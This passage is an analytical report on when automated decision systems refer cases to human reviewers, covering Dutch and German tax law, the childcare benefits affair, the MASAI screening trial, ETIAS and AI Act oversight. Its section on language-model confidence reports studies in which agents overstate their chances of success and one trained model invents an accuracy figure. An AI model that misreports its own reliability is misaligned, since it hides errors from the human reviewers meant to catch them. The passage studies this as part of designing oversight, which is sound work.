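At the lender, the profile does influence the later decision. If p is 0.04, the software's confidence is high enough that it does not refer the file, and it refuses the loan because of the same p. When a tax return is not selected, the administration accepts the taxpayer's own figures by default, but a loan application has no such default. The refusal is itself based on profiling, so the authority's reason for calling non-selection harmless does not apply.

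Not referring a case can also harm the applicant here. The 45 applicants with the misread payslips lost their loans partly because no reviewer opened their files. If reviewers would have spotted two-thirds of these errors, 30 of the applicants lost a loan because of the referral rule. Pels Rijcken made a similar point about tax, noting that missing a chance of an advantage can also be a disadvantage.

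Treating non-referral as a significant decision too would make less practical difference to a private lender than it might seem, because each automatic refusal already needs an exception under Article 22. But a refused applicant could probably demand an explanation of the referral rule as well as of the credit model, and the lender would then have to explain why 0.9 was high enough to skip human review.

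Automatic approvals look more like accepted tax returns, since the applicants get what they asked for, but the approval also depends on p, so the two decisions are no easier to separate. A closer parallel would be a lender that uses a fixed income table to determine who gets a loan and a model only to choose whose payslips staff verify.

The authority's view of people who *are* selected applies much better to lending. A referred applicant may wait a few days and have to send another payslip, which is an ordinary check. If the software would otherwise have refused the applicant, the referral is also a chance of approval. That would change if the lender kept a "doubtful" label on the applicant's record and referred every later application because of it, or passed the label to a credit agency.

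### Cases that the software must refer

The authority also held that software that automates decisions on payments and benefits must itself detect cases where correcting a wrong decision later might not be enough. It derives this from Dutch administrative law, which often requires an agency to let people give their views before it decides against them, but allows it to skip this step for payments and benefits if an objection can later undo all the harm from a wrong decision.

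The authority's example is a surprising or relatively large sum that someone has to pay soon and that could force them into an irreversible step. The software must remove such a case from automatic processing so that the person can respond first. Whether a sum is large depends partly on the person's income and wealth. A €4,000 demand might only irritate one household but force another to sell the car its earner drives to work. The software must also remove a case if the agency may hold relevant information that it cannot process automatically.

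For these cases, then, a regulator has required self-triggered review, and the software's confidence is the wrong trigger. Software can be 99% certain that someone owes €4,000 and still have to stop for review. A hardship trigger needs information about the person's circumstances, which the agency may not have.

The duty also works in the citizen's favour, and the authority thinks the software should also flag signs that a taxpayer has made a mistake to their own disadvantage. This qualifies its view that not selecting a return is harmless, since a taxpayer who forgets a deduction loses money when the administration accepts the return as filed. The duty binds public bodies, not private lenders, but a lender could use a similar trigger for refusals that may lead to someone losing a home.

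### The childcare benefits affair

The authority warned about repeated checks and shared labels, and both had already occurred in the Netherlands. In the childcare benefits affair, the Dutch authorities wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded their benefits back. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, describes how the benefits agency used a risk model until 2020 to score applications for rent and childcare benefits, and sent those with high scores to a special team for manual review. The State Secretary for Finance later pointed out that people always made the decisions on entitlement.

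Human review did not protect these applicants. The officials knew a file was high-risk but not why. Some told the accountancy firm PwC, which investigated the model in 2023, that they may have searched parents' documents more carefully for evidence to confirm the score. Parents had to produce annual statements, records of childcare hours and proof of payment, sometimes for several years. The model disproportionately selected people without Dutch nationality, single parents, and families with an income below €20,000.

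A high score could also bring in the agency's fraud team, which could enter a parent in a fraud register. Half of the people in the register were also on a watch list, and for a long time the agency selected every application and change they submitted for manual review. Some people in the register could not get a payment arrangement for their debts. PwC could not establish how often a score led to registration, because there were other routes into the register. It did find that the agency put forward 561 addresses for joint investigations with other bodies, 56 of them solely because of the risk score.

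Referral often protects the applicant, and a lender would normally describe it that way. But the benefits agency's model referred people to officials as suspects, and the officials treated them as suspects. Even a careful reviewer may read a file marked "high risk" differently from one marked "income unclear". The lender should therefore record in neutral terms why the software referred a file, and delete the flag once a reviewer has dealt with it, unless there is a good reason to keep it.

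Amsterdam tried a more careful design in 2023. In a pilot of about four months, software examined 1,582 applications for social assistance and flagged 408 for a closer look. To limit confirmation bias, the city gave staff a checklist for deciding whether a flagged application needed further investigation. Çapkurt thinks this was probably not a solely automated decision, because staff had real discretion over what to do with the flag. The software selected applications more effectively than the manual process, but the city dropped it because it could not rule out bias.

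### Five conditions for selection without a specific law

The authority allows public bodies to use automated risk selection without specific legislation if they meet five conditions:

1. The agency has investigated the risk of discrimination and dealt with it, basing its rules on relevant, validated statistical research.
2. It checks periodically whether the rules discriminate after all.
3. The selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human involvement.
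4. The selection does not automatically have other significant effects, for instance because the agency stores or shares it.
5. The person can learn about the selection and the reason for it, at the latest when the agency announces its final decision. The explanation may be more general if details would undermine fraud checks.

Under the second condition, the authority excludes selection rules whose criteria nobody can properly test, such as the weights in a neural network, because someone who suspects discrimination could not prove it in court. Read literally, this would stop a public body from using a neural network's confidence score to choose which applicants to check, even if the score worked well.

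The third condition requires the official to know how the selection works and how it influences the final decision. If a computer in effect decides on a home visit and the official does not know the rule it used, the authority regards the visit as the result of a fully automated decision. Similarly, a reviewer at the lender would need to know why the software referred a file, for example that two payslips did not match and that this had lowered p.

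### The criticism

Çapkurt objects that three of the conditions do not help decide whether Article 22 applies. Preventing discrimination, checking for it and informing people are important duties under the GDPR, but performing them does not make a decision less automated. She also rejects the knowledge requirement, because Article 22 does not prescribe what an official must know, and the test under the SCHUFA judgment is how strongly the score determines what its recipient does. In her view, if a profile alone determines whether an agency investigates someone, the choice to investigate is probably a solely automated decision in its own right.

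Çapkurt is right about the logic of Article 22, and the authority's response partly concedes the point. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025) reports the authority's reply that it had never meant to confine its advice to Article 22. The benefits affair gives the authority more support on the official's knowledge than Çapkurt allows. An official can know the algorithm and still follow it blindly, so knowledge cannot be the whole test. But officials who do not know why a file is suspect have little basis for contradicting the score.

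Çapkurt's other objection is that the authority overlooked the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Profiling by a public body interferes with that right and needs a sufficiently precise legal basis, so an agency may need legislation even if Article 22 does not require it. In 2020 a court in The Hague refused to apply the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, because the legislation violated this right. The authority denies that it overlooked fundamental rights.

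Other scholars are also unconvinced. Drouen and colleagues report that Zwenne, Voorn and Zamani found the authority ambivalent about what counts as a decision. They saw some merit in both readings, but thought the case law most supports treating the selection as a prohibited decision in itself when it significantly affects someone.

### The cabinet's reply and government practice

The Dutch cabinet adopted the authority's conclusion on 3 December 2024, but said that each process needs its own assessment. Çapkurt reports that the cabinet also used the advice to refuse a parliamentary request to publish all the government's profiling algorithms, arguing that they fell outside the Article 22 prohibition. She calls this very strange. It is hard to defend, because whether a selection tool falls outside the prohibition depends on what officials do with its output, which the cabinet could not know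 without looking at each tool.

A year later, Drouen and colleagues asked public bodies how they were meeting the five conditions, using a questionnaire sent to 86 organisations and group interviews with eleven. Of the 50 that answered the question about automated risk selection, 22% used it and 10% did not know whether they did. Most of the tools were simple decision trees, not AI. The researchers had the impression that the tools described to them fell outside the Article 22 prohibition, but they did not examine any tool in use, and some organisations were still finding out which tools they had.

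The findings on the conditions were mixed. All eleven organisations reviewed their tools periodically, but some checked only that the technology worked. Most had not explicitly considered the risk of discrimination while developing and managing the tools. The researchers found no sign that organisations automatically stored or shared the results for other uses, though they could not rule out that older tools kept selecting the same people.

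Almost all the organisations took human involvement for granted. Many said that selection only sets priorities and does not change how an official handles the file. That may be true of a simple rule that flags incomplete forms, but the officials who reviewed high-risk benefit files told PwC otherwise. One organisation mixes randomly chosen cases into its checks, despite the expense, because it thinks staff who see only likely offenders will start to believe that everyone breaks the rules. The lender could likewise add some unreferred applications to its reviewers' queue without marking them.

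## Whether systems refer the cases that need a person

Article 14 requires effective oversight, so whether a lender can lawfully rely on referral depends partly on how many of the software's mistakes reach a reviewer and how many of those the reviewer corrects. Some systems refer most of their errors, but many language models overestimate their chance of being right, and a reviewer may judge a file differently because the software referred it.

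### Counting the errors

Suppose the software would get 300 of the 1,000 referred applications wrong without review, and gets 180 of the other 9,000 wrong. (It is somewhat better than the system in the earlier example, which made about 270 such errors.) An error here is an answer that a careful person with the full file would not give under the lender's credit policy. Suppose also that reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see.

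| | Applications | Errors by the software | Corrected | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 1,000 | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Unreferred | 9,000 | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| All | 10,000 | 480 | 240 | 240 |

With referral, reviewers see 300 of the 480 errors, or 62.5%. If the lender had picked 1,000 files at random, reviewers would have seen about 48, so selecting files by confidence score shows them roughly six times as many errors. Review lowers the final error rate from 4.8% to 2.4%.

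Better reviewers could remove at most 60 of the 240 remaining errors, because the other 180 are in files nobody opened. The calculation also leaves out errors that reviewers introduce. If they overturn the software's leaning in 5% of the 700 referred files where it was right, they add 35 errors, for a total of 275.

As the 180 show, a good record in the queue is weak evidence about the process as a whole. This doesn't mean the lender should send every application to staff. If people decided all 10,000 and erred in 4% of them, they would make 400 errors.

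### What a random check can measure

The lender does not know the figure of 180, but can estimate it by having someone decide afresh a random sample of 450 unreferred files. Some statutes require this kind of check. If the true error rate is 2%, that person would find about nine errors.

The nine errors found in 450 files could easily have been six or twelve by chance. At the usual 95% level, the result is compatible with true error rates from about 0.9% to 3.8%, or roughly 80 to 340 errors among the 9,000 files. The sample is large enough to refute a vendor's promise of one confident error in a thousand, but too small to show whether the rate has risen from 2% to 3% since last month. Twelve monthly samples with the same result would narrow the range to about 1.6% to 2.4%, provided that neither the software nor the applicants changed much during the year.

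The check does little for individual applicants, since it leaves about 171 errors in place. It can also miss what the errors have in common, because the sample includes on average only about two of the 45 applicants with misread payslips, and the checker might well take those for unrelated mistakes. She should decide each file without seeing the software's answer.

### How well language models estimate their own reliability

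A confidence score needs to be calibrated, so that answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. It also needs to discriminate, which means that right answers tend to have higher scores than wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than scores that don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If every score is 0.05 too high, the lender can raise its threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 and refer the files it originally meant to refer. Changing the threshold won't help if right and wrong answers have the same scores.

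The study closest to the lender's situation used real loan applications. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight language models several kinds of recorded human decisions, including approvals and rejections from the lending platform LendingClub. Each model predicted the human decision and then either acted on its prediction or escalated the case to a person. The best rule compares two costs. If a wrong action costs *w*, a review costs *r* and the prediction is right with probability *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *w*, so the model should escalate when:

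*p* < 1 − *r*/*w*

The lender's threshold of 0.9 is therefore optimal if an error costs ten times as much as a review.

The researchers gave each model the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for the case, then estimated the model's threshold in practice, meaning the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. This was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same company. For Llama 3.3 70B the estimate was above 100%, so it would escalate most cases even if the rule were never wrong. A lender that tells a model to "ask if unsure" could therefore see its review queue grow or shrink dramatically when it changes models, even if it keeps the same instruction.

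The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy estimate of 80% against an actual 78%, but its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Its estimate was 38 percentage points too low for one set of loan applications and 27 points too high for one set of online comments.

Instructions and training improved the models' decisions about when to escalate. When the prompt set the penalty for a wrong answer at four times the penalty for escalating, and the model had more room to reason, GPT-5-mini chose the option with the lower expected penalty in 87.1% of cases instead of 64.7%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained a small Qwen model on worked examples of this calculation, and it then chose correctly almost every time. But when they removed the accuracy figure from the prompt,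 its score fell to about 84% because it made one up. The training had taught the model to apply the rule, but someone still had to supply a reliable accuracy figure.

The gap is often wider for AI agents and other systems working on long, hard tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 programming tasks, and agents built on the same models then estimated whether the finished work was correct. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model on 100 open conjectures in geometry.

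| Model | Study | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Kaddour and colleagues | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Kaddour and colleagues | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kaddour and colleagues | 61% | 27% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Khaitan and colleagues | 62% | 10% |

On the programming tasks, discrimination was also poor, between 0.51 and 0.58. Kaddour and colleagues warn that it would be dangerous to accept work with high estimates automatically and send only the rest to human reviewers. When the agents were asked to look for bugs before giving an estimate, they confidently predicted success on 45% of the tasks they failed, down from 72%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, this only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, which a simple statistical correction would have done better. The mathematical model's estimates were far too high, but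 they tended to be higher for the conjectures it resolved, so they might be somewhat useful for ranking.

Overconfidence seems to be a bigger obstacle to referral than recklessness. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered models a series of programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models chose roughly rationally given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. After some failures, several models accepted fewer contracts and earned more. In a separate experiment, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through long programming tasks, which is worrying for an agent that should stop partway and ask for help.

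More capable models are not reliably better at recognizing when they may be wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, although two models did better than the human tester. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a current ranking of models on factual questions, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Argon is the least likely to give a wrong answer when it could have abstained. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that agents working through a computer's command line were overconfident by 13 to 41 percentage points, with the largest gaps in a small model.

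Referral can nevertheless work well. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a model answered 1,218 test prompts and made about 89 errors, a rate of 7.3%. The least confident fifth of its answers contained about 64 of those errors, or 72%, which is better than the lender's 62.5%. Setting that fifth aside left 975 answers with 25 errors, a rate of 2.6%. Agents can also improve with training. The method in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewards an agent for confidence that matches its eventual results. In small text-based environments, the agent became better at identifying early which tasks it would fail, but not at identifying which attempts at the same task would fail.

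Most of these studies used confidence that a language model stated in words or implied by its choices. Conventional credit software calculates *p* from data, and its vendor can correct the scores against thousands of past cases. The overconfidence of programming agents is therefore weak evidence about the lender's original system, but it is much more relevant if the lender replaces that system with a language model.

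### Confident errors and changing conditions

The worst mistakes for referral are those a system makes with high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined 167 wrong answers from models made by six leading laboratories. The models had stated confidence above 80 out of 100 in 120 of them, or 72%. The share falls to about half when the wrong answers are identified using a revised scoring, but even then, a system that referred only answers with confidence of 80 or below would have failed to refer a large part of the errors.

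*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested an extreme case, a language model on a consumer device. The model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 out of 100, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance (a discrimination score of 0.471). A lender that referred cases to a person only when such a confidence score fell below 90 would refer hardly any.

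Even a good confidence score can stop working when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined models that interpret satellite and aerial images. On ordinary test images, setting aside the 10% of answers in which the models were least confident made the rest more accurate. As the researchers altered the images more severely, this benefit disappeared, and for the most overconfident models the remaining answers became less accurate than the full set. The models' own confidence did not reveal the change.

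The same could happen to the lender in a recession, when incomes that used to be safe no longer are. Suppose errors among the 9,000 rise from 180 to 400 while the queue stays at 1,000. The reviewers would see the usual number of files, but the random check would find about 20 errors instead of nine.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Some of the best evidence for letting an AI score decide how much human attention each case gets comes from medicine. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two breast screening groups between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan. For the other half, software scored each scan first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk, and that the software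 also helped them find suspicious areas. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans scored by software went to a single radiologist.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the group with AI support and 5.0 in the group without it, an increase of 29%. The radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI support.

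Higher detection doesn't show how many cancers the radiologists missed, so the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

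This trial supports less than a lender might claim. A person read every scan, and the score determined only whether a second person read it too. The lender's equivalent would be to have one person review each of the 10,000 applications and a second person review the riskiest 1,000. The trial also tested triage and help with detection together, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from triage.

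The lender could usefully copy the follow-up. It can see which approved borrowers fail to repay, but it cannot see whether refused applicants would have repaid unless it lends to some of them anyway. Its most troubling errors, refusals of people who would have repaid, are therefore harder to count than interval cancers.

### Unequal referral between groups

An average can also hide a group for which referral works badly. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let image and text classifiers skip the cases in which their confidence was lowest. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy rose less or fell for the groups where it was lowest. On one text dataset, skipping half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the lowest-accuracy group and from 77% to 95% for the next-lowest. On a set of celebrity photographs,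 accuracy fell for the lowest-accuracy group because the classifier was wrong about that group more often when its confidence was high.

Jones and colleagues largely solved this by training the classifiers to be about equally accurate for every group before they skipped any cases. That requires group labels in the training data, which a lender may not have. Others have since designed rules that balance abstentions between groups or, as in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), are easier to understand. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that researchers usually check only broad groups, so a system may still do badly on a small group within one of them. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) finds a similar problem in medicine, where software can keep the harder or rarer cases and refer easier ones to a person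 if its confidence is unreliable for particular conditions.

A system can refer different groups at similar rates, and a difference in rates isn't always unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested software that predicts how pupils will answer maths questions. The software abstained in 19% to 22% of cases for every gender group. It abstained less often for younger pupils (15% to 18%) than for older ones (22% to 29%), most likely because older pupils get harder questions.

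At the lender, a group can be worse off if the software refers too many of its members or too few. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants are recent immigrants with short credit histories. If the software refers 300 of them, they wait longer than other applicants. If it refers only 100, the same 10% as for everyone else, the referral rates look fair. But 54 of the 180 unseen errors might be among the 900 immigrants it does not refer, a rate of 6%, compared with 1.6% for the rest. The random check of 450 files would include only about 45 of these immigrants and three of the errors, so the lender would have to sample the group more heavily to find out whether its error rate is higher.

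British law may already cover the first kind of disadvantage. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that an uncertainty threshold can be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though it applies to everyone equally. A claimant would have to show that the threshold puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, such as longer waits and decisions that vary from one loan officer to the next. The lender could then try to justify the threshold as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A court would consider whether there were less discriminatory options, such as recalibrating the scores or using different thresholds for different groups.

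The paper's preferred design shows the reviewer every prediction and puts a warning on the uncertain ones instead of withholding them. The paper assumes that a person decides every case in both designs. At the lender, one of the two tracks has no person, so the difference in treatment is larger. The paper also cautions against assuming that human review helps the disadvantaged group, and cites evidence that most human overrides are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged.

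### How a referral affects the reviewer

Reviewers may correct fewer than the assumed 80% of the errors they see, because a referral can change how they judge. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for hospital patients with breathing failure. Everyone first handled three cases without AI. In the next six, one group saw all of the AI's predictions, including the wrong ones. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few of the right ones.

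| Decisions where the software was mostly wrong | Without AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The drop from 62% to 50% is automation bias. Withholding the software's wrong predictions eliminated the unneeded treatments they had caused, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Some may have taken a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not. The increase in missed treatments was mostly among clinicians who had never used such tools, which suggests that experience helps, but the study was too small to confirm this.

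Simulations of referral usually assume that people decide a referred case as they would without an AI, and this experiment is good evidence against that assumption. A loan officer might likewise read "the system is unsure" as evidence against the applicant. If the flag reduced her correction rate from 80% to 60%, the lender would have 300 errors instead of 240. The lender can test for this by giving its staff similar files with and without the flag.

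### Why the duty on automation bias is hard to enforce

Article 14(4)(b) requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier explain that an authority would struggle to prove a breach because awareness is a state of mind. They reject the argument that a vendor could meet the duty by putting a warning in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. If overseers still defer to the software, that could be evidence that the vendor's measures failed.

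However, it is difficult to show that reviewers deferred. A reviewer who accepts one wrong recommendation may simply have made a mistake, and psychologists need many decisions, usually from an experiment, to establish a bias. Re-creating a workplace for such a test after something has gone wrong would be slow and expensive.

A court would also need to know what the unbiased answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose vendor treats selection as fair if women's success rate is at least 80% of men's. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the figure is 75%, below the vendor's threshold. The employer's overseer may still consider the result fair, and discrimination law does not require her to use the vendor's threshold. It is then hard to tell whether she deferred to the software or used her own judgement. They conclude that, for now, the only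 workable proof is testimony from experts who examine the working conditions, for instance by checking time stamps for decisions made too quickly.

The duty also falls partly on the wrong party. The Act places it expressly on the vendor, who controls the screen and the instructions, but workload, training and staffing also cause automation bias, and the lender controls those. Laux and Ruschemeier think the lender's duty to assign competent and supported overseers can extend to the causes it controls. They also want technical standards to refer to the current state of research and to cover other biases. A vendor that worries only about over-reliance may design a system that encourages reviewers to disagree, and they will then overturn more correct answers.

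Over-reliance is somewhat easier to prove under self-triggered review than in their examples, because reviewers who receive 1,000 files a month soon make enough decisions to show a pattern. Those decisions do not show over-reliance in the other 9,000 files, where no reviewer made a decision that an expert could examine.

### Green's criticism and the replies

Ben Green made a more fundamental criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assume, without testing it, that people can perform the oversight expected of them, when the evidence suggests they cannot. In his view, such policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. Before adopting an algorithm, Green would require an agency to justify using one at all, produce evidence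 that the proposed oversight works, and then undergo public review.

In one reply, Langer and colleagues accept most of this and try to make the legal duty testable. They cite Green in support of testing oversight by experiment and suggest, for example, running an experiment when a checklist leaves doubt. Experiments would answer the complaint about untested assumptions, but not the one about whether an agency should use the algorithm at all.

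The MASAI trial counters Green's pessimism by showing that people and software can work well together. Radiologists working with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. The trial equally supports Green's demand for evidence, since researchers tested the whole arrangement. But radiologists read every scan, so the trial did not test whether an AI system can decide which scans a person needs to see.

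People may also value human involvement for reasons other than accuracy. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate some human error so that people keep making the decisions. This is a reasonable defence of the reviewer's part in the 1,000 referred applications, even if she makes mistakes, but it does not help a lender defend the 9,000 that no person decided.

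Green's warning about false security applies especially to referral, because the lender can truthfully report that its staff corrected 240 errors last month without knowing that 180 others went out. Under Green's approach, the lender would have to estimate both figures before launching the system. Article 14 does not expressly require either estimate, but without an estimate of the missed errors, it is hard to see how the lender could show that its oversight is effective.

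## Laws that fix the trigger themselves

The AI Act and the GDPR mostly let organisations choose when their software should refer a case to a person, but some narrower laws restrict that choice. German tax law sets conditions for automatically selecting cases for human review, and EU border law lists the events that send a traveller's file to an official. Newer laws on platform work and health insurance reserve certain decisions for people, however high the software's confidence.

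### Automatic tax assessment in Germany

Germany's Taxation Modernization Act added rules on fully automatic assessment to the Fiscal Code. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* notes that the Act entered into force on 1 January 2017. The government wanted officials to concentrate on the returns that needed checking. In its explanatory memorandum, which the Bundestag published with the bill, it set a goal of cutting processing times from an average of more than 40 days to at most ten for returns that software handles alone.

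Section 155(4) (text reproduced by the publisher Haufe) lets a tax office issue an assessment by software alone unless there is cause for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can create that cause by using a field that section 150(7) requires on any return that could lead to a fully automatic assessment. The field is for anything she thinks an official should look at. If she writes there that half of a repair bill relates to a flat she rents out, an official must look at the point even if the software finds no risk in the return.

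This field lets the taxpayer comment before the assessment, whereas the GDPR's right to human intervention usually helps only after a decision. This matters more because section 91(2) lets tax offices skip the usual hearing when they issue assessments automatically. A lender could put a similar field on its application form and send every application that uses it to staff. An applicant with a gap in employment would know to explain it. But most of the 45 applicants with misread payslips would have left the field empty, because they did not know the layout would cause errors.

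Section 88(5) covers the tax office's own trigger. It lets the authorities use automated risk management systems to judge which returns need further investigation, on at least four conditions:

- random selection must pick a sufficient number of cases for officials to review comprehensively;
- officials must examine the cases that the system flags;
- officials must be able to choose cases for comprehensive review themselves;
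- the authorities must regularly review whether the system is meeting its objectives.

Each condition repairs a different weakness of self-triggered review.

Random selection exposes mistakes that the software does not flag. According to the memorandum, one purpose of the random cases is to test how well the sorting works. An official reviews the whole return and can therefore find kinds of error that no rule covers yet.

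It also has a constitutional purpose. The memorandum relies on a 2004 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, under which a tax can be unconstitutional if the rules for collecting it largely prevent its enforcement. The state therefore has to verify what taxpayers declare, and an inadequate return must carry a reasonable risk of detection. Suppose a rule flags work expenses above €5,000 and a taxpayer invents expenses of €4,900. If no other rule applies, no official will review that return. If officials also review one in every 100 unflagged returns, the taxpayer has a 1% chance of review each year and can't avoid it by staying below a limit.

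The German duty to examine flagged cases prevents what can happen in the Dutch tax system, where a second automatic selection can drop flagged returns when staff are short. Under the memorandum, the examination can cover anything from a single point to the whole return, but assistants who have no power to decide tax cases may not carry it out. A German tax office with too few officials could still loosen its rules so that the system flags fewer returns.

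Because officials can choose cases themselves, the software does not control everything they see. An official who finds the same invented expense in three returns from one tax adviser can open the adviser's other returns, even if the system rated them low-risk. At the lender, a reviewer who worked out that the software was misreading one employer's payslips could pull that employer's other staff out of the 9,000. But this power is of little use to someone with a full queue and an hourly target for files.

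Regular review deals with triggers that have stopped working well. The random cases make this review possible, but section 88(5) does not specify how many are "sufficient" or how often the review must take place.

People outside the administration can hardly check either point. The authorities must not publish details of the system if that could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. According to the memorandum, taxpayers might otherwise adapt their returns to it. Courts, audit bodies and parliaments may receive the details but may not publish them. The tax judges Lutter and Kreth, commenting on the draft law for the German Association of Judges in 2015, objected that secret instructions and secret risk systems would shift too much of the legislature's power to the executive.

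Their objection is strongest for the share of returns picked at random. Publishing that share would tell tax evaders their minimum risk of being picked but not how to avoid being flagged, so the case for keeping it secret is weak. The case for hiding the selection rules is better, provided a court can examine them when a taxpayer complains.

Section 88(5) also does not restrict the technology used. The University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems* describes German tax authorities using machine learning to predict risks in returns and to verify returns automatically. Officials may therefore have to review a system whose criteria no official wrote, which makes the randomly selected cases even more important.

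The lender could adopt all four conditions without much redesign, but it would still need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR for its 9,000 decisions. German tax offices have an advantage because section 155(4) can serve as legal authorisation under Article 22, as long as the law also provides suitable safeguards.

### Travel authorisations

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require visitors who don't need a visa, such as British and American tourists, to get permission before travelling to most of Europe. Regulation (EU) 2018/1240, which set it up, divides applications between software and officials according to whether automatic checks produce a "hit".

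ETIAS is not yet in operation. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the EU had postponed it indefinitely, and Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) found in mid-October that it still had no launch date. Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* quotes a promise of several months' notice on the EU's travel website, so ETIAS cannot start before 2027.

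Under Article 21 of the regulation, the system will issue an authorisation automatically if the checks produce no hit. A hit can come from several sources:

- a match with a record in a police or border database, for example of a stolen passport;
- the applicant's own "yes" to a question about matters such as serious criminal convictions;
- a match with a watchlist of people suspected of terrorism or other serious crime;
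- a match with a risk indicator, which combines features such as age range, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation.

When a database, the watchlist or a risk indicator produces the hit, officials in a central unit first check whether the data actually match. An applicant who merely shares a name with a wanted person should get an authorisation at this stage. If the match is correct or doubt remains, the file goes to officials in one of the participating countries, who process it manually. They must assess each applicant individually and may never refuse one automatically because of a risk indicator.

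The software can therefore approve a traveller on its own but cannot refuse one. A lender that automates approvals and sends all provisional refusals to staff works similarly, except that many ETIAS hits will end in approval. Approval is also less final than a loan contract, because a border guard can still turn the traveller away.

For certain confirmed matches, such as an alert for refusing the person entry at the border, the regulation requires the official to refuse the application. The human check then protects the applicant against mistaken identity but does not review whether the alert was justified.

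Risk indicators leave more room for judgement, but the central unit, not the legislature, writes this part of the trigger. The unit defines, tests and revises the indicators after consulting a board of representatives from the participating countries and EU agencies.

Statewatch's *Europe's uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* reports that eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases, has announced that ETIAS may use AI, although nobody has decided how. It adds that the AI Act gives EU information systems already operating before 2 August 2027 extra years to comply. Software that rewrote the risk indicators by itself would be hard to reconcile with the ETIAS regulation, which gives the central unit the task of revising them. A judgment on air passengers' data is another obstacle to such software.

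### Passenger data and criteria that change themselves

Passenger name records (PNR) are the details an airline collects with a booking, such as the route, means of payment and luggage. Under the PNR Directive (2016/681), airlines send these records to a national passenger information unit, which looks for people the authorities should examine further in connection with terrorism or serious crime. The unit's software compares the records with databases and with "pre-determined criteria", such as a suspicious combination of route and payment method.

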